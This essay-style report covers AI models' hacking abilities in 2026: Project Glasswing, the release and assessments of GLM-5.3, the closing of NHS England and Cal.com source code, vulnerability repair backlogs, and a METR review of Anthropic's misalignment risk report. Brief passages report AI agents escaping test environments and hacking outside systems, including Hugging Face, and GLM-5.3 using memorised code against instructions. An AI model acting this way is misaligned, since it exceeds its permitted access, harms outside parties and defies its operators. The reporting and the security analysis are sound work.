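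Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. A filter that removed the attacker's knowledge would also remove the defender's. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability, which is useful for cyberattacks, is also one of the things customers most want from a model. A developer would therefore struggle to sell a model that can't write or debug code, though it could probably sell one that knows little about dangerous viruses.

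In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, and extra hacking practice didn't help much. If those were the main obstacles, a model would get better at hacking as it got better at long tasks in general. Filtering out hacking texts wouldn't prevent that, because the model could learn to plan and persist from any kind of work.

The separability argument therefore leads to different conclusions for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers have a method that reduces the biological weapons risk of publishing a model's weights, though a determined group can undo it. They have nothing comparable for cyberattacks, and the decision to publish a model still depends mainly on how capable it is.

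### What open developers disclose

In late 2025 Casper and colleagues checked which safeguards developers of open models wrote about. Among organisations that had released a language model that year, they chose the ten with the most downloads and read the technical report for each one's most popular model.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
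| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 |

Even the six reports that mention training data are often vague. Two cover it in three sentences or fewer, and some of the others describe data used late in training rather than in the initial training, when a model gets most of its knowledge. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five safeguards. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes, and only two of the reports for those generators mention removing unsafe data.

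Developers may take safety measures that they don't write about, and some publish separate filters that a business can run alongside the model. But developers rarely state how much training data they removed, which is one reason nobody can say exactly why filtering failed on gpt-oss and worked for O'Brien and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to work on these safeguards. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computing used in training, so developers may worry more about the model losing useful abilities. Developers also get little credit for a safeguard that an attacker can eventually remove.

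Outsiders can make up for some of this silence when the weights are public. Hossain and colleagues could test how well 21 models resist tampering without asking the developers for access, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could look for weaknesses. This is an advantage of openness, but outsiders can't start testing before attackers do unless the developer invites them to test the model before its release.

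## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 in 2026, one restricted and one downloadable

No developer has found a way to build a model that can repair software but can't attack it, so anyone who trains a model that is very good at both must decide who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could do much of the same work, and planned to let anyone download it about two weeks later. The interval between the two releases roughly measures how much time a restriction can gain.

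### Project Glasswing and its partners

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. That takes more than finding a flaw. A browser flaw, for example, may at first only crash the browser, and an attacker needs several more steps to turn the crash into control of the computer. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), and started Project Glasswing to use it for defense.

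About 50 organisations had access at first, including the network equipment maker Cisco, the web services company Cloudflare and at least one bank. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and each had to meet its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic worked with the security industry, maintainers of public software and the US government before the expansion, but it still decided who got access. The Stanford report on foundation models had recommended that a neutral board make such decisions.

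Propelex (2026), a company blog, objected that the project did nothing to reduce the exposure of central banks, government agencies, healthcare systems and operators of critical infrastructure, because they were outside it. That was a little overstated, since a hospital also benefits when somebody repairs the software it buys. The June expansion partly met the objection by adding organisations in power, water and healthcare, two months after the first group started. The project still included only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong.

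Propelex also mentioned that a group of Discord users had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. If they did not copy the model's weights, this was a smaller failure than the LLaMA leak, because Anthropic could shut them out again.

The blogger jyn disliked seeing Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak, become products once the initial funding ended, but was glad that somebody had paid for them and thought they had done a lot of good.

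### A queue for repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Outsiders couldn't check the total, because publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The knowledge-imbalance objection applies here, although Anthropic had a good reason for withholding the list. Mozilla supplied some outside evidence. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

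Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had sent some of the findings to independent security firms to check.

| Flaws of high or critical severity in public projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and as serious as estimated, among those checked | 1,094 |
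| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly.)

The model was right that a flaw existed nine times in ten, and right about its severity six times in ten. If the partners' 10,000 were also unchecked estimates, the same rates would leave about 6,200 serious flaws, still far more than any of these organisations was used to handling.

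More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected the figure to rise, since most of the reports were recent and it had probably missed some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

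Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. These flaws may have been easier to fix, so the comparison with the 75 is rough. Still, it suggests that a firm with paid programmers could fix many flaws without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means.

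Heartbleed went unnoticed because too few people were reading important public code. Models have made that reading much less work, but now too few people can confirm flaws, write patches and get users to install them. Restricting access to the best model does little about that shortage, though it does delay the point at which attackers use similar models to read the same code.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

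Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

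The partners, which included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, did work similar to Glasswing on a smaller scale. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they and Z.ai found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were of medium to high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Two weeks is enough time to notice a bad fault in a model's safeguards, but not nearly enough for the makers of 269 programs to fix the vulnerabilities and for their users to update.

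By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5 per cent, just ahead of the 83.8 per cent scored by Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building an exploit, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5, according to KrASIA. This is a fairly good profile for a public model, because defenders can often repair a flaw without building an exploit, while attackers can't do much without one. But its ExploitBench score was more than double that of GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier.

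### The assessments of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

CAISI had explained its general method in July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute of an earlier open-weight model. The method combines results from several sets of tasks into one score, using statistics adapted from exams to account for some questions being harder than others. A model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so an even chance of success rises to about 91 per cent. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models for these tests, to measure the most they could do.

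That is a fair way to compare ability, but it understates how useful an open model is to a criminal, who doesn't have to get past such safeguards.

The July assessment included ExploitBench, a set of tasks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each task gives the model a known flaw to exploit in stages: reach the faulty code, crash it, read and change the browser's memory, and finally make the browser run code of the attacker's choosing. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model CAISI had tested by July, never completed the final stage. The best closed models completed it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

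Anthropic published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, on 29 September. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model resembled Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

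Both models failed about seven times out of eight, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, twenty attempts would produce at least one working exploit 93 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may succeed repeatedly against one flaw and never against another. Repeated attempts would therefore still help an attacker, but by less than this figure suggests.

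GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse in tests by Anthropic and by the security company Irregular.

Anthropic had an interest in these findings, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and a dangerous GLM-5.3 made Anthropic's caution in April look wise. The independent tests are therefore stronger evidence. The US government has its own rivalry with China, but the AI safety institute in Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency also tested the model and found it more than twice as able as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai, which wanted people to use the model, had given much the same account of its abilities. Anthropic's judgement that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do is more contestable, because the increase depends on who downloads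 the model and what else they have, which no laboratory test can measure.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer tasks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a way into a simulated network and coordinate several dependent steps. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten.

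Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in well-known public programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was in the original. GLM-5.3 wrote out remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so this may not distort comparisons between models very much. It matters more for estimating how many new flaws a model would find in practice.

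### How far open models were behind

In July, before GLM-5.3 was public, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the lag at four to seven months. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave the network test less weight because it had few such networks, and they lacked the alarms and human defenders of a well-protected company.

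CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed with the lower end of AISI's range. After GLM-5.3 came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability to make a separate estimate.

| Measurement | Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
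| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking ability overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Exploit-building comparison | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months |

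The lag seems to be shorter for single, well-defined tasks than for long attacks that need planning. Barry's estimate of six or seven months also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview in everything, because counting back from August gives January or February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

An average lag can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its figure did not show whether open models would repeat the large advance that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In late July they seemed not to have done so yet, because Kimi K3 had failed to produce any complete exploits on ExploitBench. A few weeks later Z.ai announced a model that could build them, so an official who had planned around the July results would have had very little warning.

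### Few known attacks

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the alarm in October 2026 by saying that few serious attacks had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3. He did not think the model was weak; in August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* had offered Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for the model's strong results. His response concerned the gap between what a model can do in a test and what criminals do with it.

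A criminal gang needs targets, stolen passwords, a way to collect the money and some confidence that it won't get caught, none of which a better exploit provides. In June, criminals were already discussing GLM-5.2 on their forums, but the AI-made exploits that researchers saw in real attacks were still weak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If a free model had made serious hacking easy for everybody, there should have been some sign of it by October.

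But it is hard to publicly tie an attack to a particular model. Investigators can often recover an attacker's code from a victim's computers, but they usually can't tell from the code which model wrote it. Developers of closed models can check their own logs, which is how Anthropic could document an espionage campaign that used Claude. Z.ai has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies. Public cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals prefer open ones.

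If investigators could identify the model used in one attack out of fifty, then after fifty serious attacks with GLM-5.3 there would still be a better than one-in-three chance that nobody had publicly linked any of them to it. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but the true figure is probably low. By October, people had been able to download the weights for at most about two months. Many victims take longer than that to discover a break-in, and some never announce it.

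In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the larger change to come when criminals run teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. One person could then supervise several break-ins at once. Setting this up takes a while, so its absence in the first weeks is only weak evidence that it won't happen in the following year.

Lambert's point is therefore good evidence against an immediate disaster, but it doesn't do much to rule out quiet theft or spying. Measures that don't depend on identifying the model would be more informative, such as the number of serious break-ins each month, or the time between a patch's release and the first attack on people who haven't installed it.

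*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. These incidents were among the most public AI hacking of the summer, and they didn't involve criminals or open weights. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent accidents inside the company that has them.

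### What the head start was worth

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without adequate safeguards. The developer of GLM-5.3 did so in less than three months. The first partners therefore had a head start in building exploits of a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August, and the organisations that joined in June had less than three months. The advantage may have lasted longer for long attacks, where GLM-5.3 was still weaker.

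Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was even shorter. GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in AISI's tests in the same month, and by late July four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's simulated network attack. Their developers could at least monitor customers and close accounts. So for most of the summer, Anthropic's restriction delayed unsupervised use of these capabilities more than it delayed their use in general.

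The head start also looks short compared with the time software maintainers usually get before a flaw is published. Anthropic follows the convention of giving them 90 days. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period ended on 20 August, about a week before Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws by 22 May, and many of these would still have been within their 90 days when attackers could first download the model.

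Large organisations that wrote their own software and employed people to repair it gained the most from Glasswing. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and users received the fixes even if they had never heard of the project. Volunteers gained less because they received more reports than they could handle. The project did nothing directly for small companies with old software and no one left to maintain it.

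The five-month delay was still worth having. Without the restriction, attackers would have had Mythos Preview, or some way round its safeguards, on the same day as Mozilla and Cloudflare. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. But it would have been a mistake to expect more than a delay from the restriction. A column in Lawfare concluded that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a computer at home, and put more effort into securing their own systems than into keeping the models away from criminals.

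### What open weights gave defenders

Anyone with suitable computers could now scan their own code with GLM-5.3 without joining a project, proving their identity or sending confidential code to another company. That helps the organisations that Glasswing left out. With a closed model, security professionals may have to apply for permission to do ordinary work. Anthropic runs a programme to verify them, because the safeguards that stop attackers also hinder people testing their employer's network.

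GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15. With the cheaper model, a volunteer who maintains a public software library, or a town council with one technician, can scan more code for the same money. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search a project's code for vulnerabilities.

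An open model has already helped in one prominent emergency. Hugging Face, the platform from which many people download open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do.

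Papadatos has the stronger argument about slow organisations. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, and the exploits would have needed only one click from a victim.

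Mozilla is among the organisations best equipped to respond because it can update its users' software automatically. A hospital that updates slowly is exposed for longer. Each flaw that defenders repair in public gives attackers another clue, so the benefit of cheap scanning depends on shortening the time before users install the fix. Defenders can deliver updates sooner or try to give attackers less to read, which is why some organisations that had always published their source code began to close it.

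## NHS England and Cal.com close their source code

Cal.com, which sells appointment-booking software, stopped publishing its source code in April 2026 after doing so for five years. At the end of that month NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, told its staff to hide their code too. Both organisations were worried about what AI models would find in their public code, though neither publicly cited an attack that had come through it.

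### Cal.com's production code

In the company's announcement, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gave security as the "one simple reason" for the change. Breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, and people don't have the patience to find every flaw. An AI model can search a whole public codebase systematically. Pumfleet compared publishing code to giving attackers the blueprints of a vault, and mentioned a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in BSD, an open-source operating system. Human readers had missed that flaw, so the example is also evidence against relying on volunteers to check public code.

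Cal.com also couldn't tell when its code was safe. Several start-ups now sell AI tools that look for flaws, and Pumfleet complained that each tool found different ones. If that is typical, there are too many flaws for any defender to find them all, and Anderson's model favours closed code in that situation.

Cal.com closed its production code, which runs its paid service. As Mann notes in *Cal.com*, the software had been licensed under the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers an altered version online to publish the alterations. A separate commercial licence covered features for large customers. The company kept a version called Cal.diy public under the much looser MIT licence, but it had already rewritten core parts of its own version, including the code that handles logins and data. Mann's *Cal.diy* quotes the project's warning that the public version is "strictly recommended for personal,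 non-production use".

The rewriting makes secrecy more useful, because an attacker with an old copy learns little about the code Cal.com has written since. People who run Cal.diy on their own computers are worse off, because everyone can still read their code and they don't get the new login system.

A company that sells subscriptions may also gain when customers can't run the same product themselves. Cal.diy's MIT licence is some evidence against that motive, since it lets competitors build closed products on the code, which the AGPL would have prevented. Pumfleet gave no figures for attacks or flaws, so outsiders can't judge how serious the danger was. Pumfleet hoped Cal.com could return to open source one day but set no date or condition.

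### NHS England's order

NHS England acted after Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, executive director of the Software Stewardship Lab, warned it about flaws in public NHS software. The lab, a nonprofit that works to protect open-source software, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and found the flaws. According to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, Harbuz said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" but could seriously affect services the public used if somebody exploited them.

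On 29 April NHS England issued an internal rule, SDLC-8, that required staff to make all its code repositories on GitHub private by 11 May. A repository could stay public only if the Engineering Board approved an "explicit and exceptional need", and staff had until 6 May to ask. According to the guidance, as quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, public repositories could reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as source code, and models such as Mythos could take in and reason about large amounts of this material.

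A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary and would last while NHS England assessed the impact of new AI models. Jones (2026) reported in *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* that NHS England gave no end date and didn't answer a question about which threats worried it most.

AI may not have been the only reason for NHS England's order. In December 2025, months before the order, NHS England removed the pages about its open-source policy from its website and called this a routine clean-up. But according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, a source working with NHS England attributed the removal to security concerns and a belief that the organisation lacked the capacity to maintain open-source software.

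Outsiders' counts of the repositories NHS England initially closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850 by 17 May, according to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest analysis for OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. In all, four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May, including code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Näder, who campaigns for public code at the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), saw no sign in late November that NHS England was changing course, although its own service standard still required new code to be open.

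### The case against closing

Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, set out most of the objections on his blog, shkspr.mobi. One was that closing the code came too late. Eden had helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allowed anyone to republish the copies. Attackers could have made copies too. This objection is strong for old code that no one will change, but weaker for a program under active development, because a copy from May matches the current code less each month.

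Attackers can also look for flaws without the source code. They can download an app and analyse the compiled program that the computer runs, or send a website unexpected requests and study its replies. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) adds that they can analyse a service's dependencies, the outside libraries it is built on. Many of those libraries are public regardless of whether NHS England publishes its own code. If the flaws Harbuz reported were in shared libraries, as "not unique to the NHS" might suggest, hiding NHS repositories would have done little about them.

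Much of the code was also harmless. Eden describes most of the repositories as things like data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs. NHS sources told Jones that very few contained anything sensitive, and Jones lists web apps for managing clinic times among their contents. During the pandemic the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones, and Eden says this caused no security incidents. That app was a far more tempting target than one for managing clinic times, but its record predates AI models that can search for flaws on their own.

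Finally, closing the code stops outsiders from reporting faults they could have found by reading it. Harbuz, an outsider, had just shown how useful such reports could be by finding serious flaws in public software and telling its owner. The owner's response made further reports like his less likely. Harbuz said that restricting access "will not improve security".

### What an attacker saves by reading the source

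Closing source code can be worthwhile if it makes attacks slow or expensive enough, even if it doesn't stop them all. Eden goes too far in calling AI tools "just as effective" against closed software. Without the source code, an attacker probing a website sees only its replies and can't read the code to find missing checks. Closing the code hides more of a web service like Cal.com's than of an app that attackers can download and take apart.

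The amount an attacker saves by having the source code may still be too small to matter to a serious criminal. In Lee's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits from published source code for about $1,000 each. If an attacker without the code needed five times as much work, the top of the range Anderson cites, each exploit would cost about $5,000. That might deter a hobbyist but not a gang that expects a hospital to pay a large ransom.

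NHS England can still read all of its own code after closing it. It could run a strong model over the code every night and repair any flaws the model found before anyone else knew about them. When only people could read code, many organisations had to publish theirs to get much of it read, but now they can pay to have a model read it. This considerably weakens the scrutiny argument, at least for an organisation that scans its code and repairs the flaws.

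Outsiders can't tell whether NHS England is doing either. Saif Abed, who runs a cyber security consultancy, called the closure "a sensible temporary step", but expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan. The OpenSSF analysis criticises NHS England for ordering the closures without publishing a threat model, which describes who might attack and how. If NHS England lacked the capacity to maintain open-source software, private scans would only add to a backlog of repairs that nobody had time to make.

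### The government's test for closing code

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. GDS sets standards for government software. The guidance doesn't name NHS England, but it rejects "private by default" and tells departments to keep publishing their code unless they can justify an exception.

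GDS reasons that attacks succeed mainly because a system has weaknesses and its owner is slow to repair them, and that publishing the code causes neither problem. It concedes that source code gives attackers a modest advantage, which may grow with AI, but thinks the advantage is usually too small to justify closing everything. It offers little evidence for this, referring to "user research" but citing no measurement of how much faster attackers work with the source code.

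A department can close code on these grounds only if the system already meets a minimum standard. It needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, deadlines for patching the serious ones, and automatic checks for outdated components and for passwords left in the code. A department that falls short must provide the staff or retire the system, and may not close the code instead.

Once the system meets the standard, the department can apply for an exception by writing a short threat model. The threat model must state who the attacker is, what publication would add, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow and temporary, and the department must have it reapproved periodically.

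In September 2026, the UK's housing ministry opened the source code of the system it uses to manage data from Homes for Ukraine, a scheme in which people in Britain house refugees from the war. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, explains that other public bodies can save money by reusing the code, but that some code may need to stay private for security reasons. The data would interest criminals, so this is a harder test case for open code than an app for clinic times.

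The table applies the threat model to two parts of a system that is assumed to meet the minimum standard. The second part, a set of rules for detecting fraud, is an invented example.

| What the department must state | Code that decides who can see a record | Rules that flag suspicious hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Someone who wants refugees' addresses | A dishonest host who wants the scheme's payments |
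| What publication adds | A quicker way to find mistakes in the checks | The exact thresholds that trigger an inquiry |
| The path to harm | Find a mistake and use it before the team repairs it | Read the thresholds and stay just below them |
| Reasonable decision | Publish | Keep private, and review in six months |

The attacker who wants addresses needs a flaw, and the ministry can look for flaws with the same kind of model before it publishes the code. But publishing even flawless code would help the dishonest host, because the rules stop working once people know them. This is close to Swire's point about hidden cameras. The ministry could keep the rules in a private file and publish everything else.

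The test doesn't cover undiscovered flaws, which were what NHS England feared, because nobody can describe a specific route to harm through a flaw that nobody has found. GDS's answer is to repair flaws quickly once they are found. That does little to help a team that can't, and GDS doesn't let such a team hide its code while it catches up. A hospital also can't always retire a system it depends on. NHS England could have made a good case for hiding the repositories with known, unrepaired flaws for a few weeks. Keeping code that produces health statistics hidden half a year later is much harder to defend.

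The guidance hasn't changed NHS England's policy. OpenSSF says NHS England is largely independent of central government in digital matters and that enforcement of GDS standards is inconsistent. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Eden suggested that GDS might need the power to veto decisions to close source code. GDS had warned that closure can become "a one-way door", because teams working in private drift apart and their code becomes harder to publish again.

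### Finding flaws and repairing them

Scanning code, in public or in private, improves security only if somebody repairs the flaws. Anthropic's records of its scans of open-source software show how far repairs have fallen behind. The table covers flaws of every severity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone checks it.

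| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The November count includes other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, so the daily rates are approximate.

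At these rates, the outside firms would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if Claude found nothing new. Maintainers would need nearly four years to repair the flaws already reported to them. The second estimate may be too high, since Anthropic probably misses some repairs, and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an outside check may be false. The share of reported flaws known to be repaired doubled between May and November, from 6 to 12 per cent.

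Anthropic considers human checking the slowest step, which is true of the steps it controls. At least 922 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed were still unreported. But maintainers received six or seven new reports for every flaw they were known to have repaired, so faster checking alone would mostly add to their backlog.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that gives open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models and sends them the results straight away, without human review. By then Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem by leaving the checking to maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how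 much time they have.

Anthropic largely accepts the point about time. It acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and intends the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A vital but understaffed project, such as OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed, would have been a poor candidate.

False alarms are only a small part of the burden. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's figure counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Somebody has to read all of these and decide what to do.

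GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried sending maintainers fewer reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, fewer than one in twenty became a report. Projects received an average of 16 or 17 each, which a small team might manage. But two rich companies did this for only six projects, while Anthropic alone had sent reports to 680.

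A project can also reduce the work by deciding in advance which attacks matter. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, reviewed a written threat model for each project before scanning it. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that this cut the cost of a scan by about a fifth and let maintainers leave out findings outside the model. So a threat model, which GDS requires only from departments that want to close code, is also useful to departments that keep it open.

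Linus's law relies on having enough people to find bugs, but AI models have now made many kinds of bug easier to find than to fix. More readers won't shorten the repair backlog, and an attacker with a similar model can find the same bugs in public code before anyone fixes them.

Private code has the same shortage of people to repair it, and only its owner can add more. NHS England can replace many of its outside readers with a model, but if it is short of maintainers, closing the code also shut out some of the people who could have helped with repairs.

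## Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, and what outsiders still cannot know

Nobody outside NHS England can tell whether it scans the code it now keeps private. Closed models pose the same problem on a larger scale. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outsiders read some of their internal records. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has published several of these reviews. Readers can use them to compare what a company told the public with what it told the reviewers.

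### The August risk report and its withheld examples

Anthropic writes a full version of its risk reports for internal use and a redacted version for the public. The August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight claims to build its case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Some are about the models, such as the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Others are about the company's safeguards, which Anthropic thought only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if a model did have such misalignment.

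In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither. Its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

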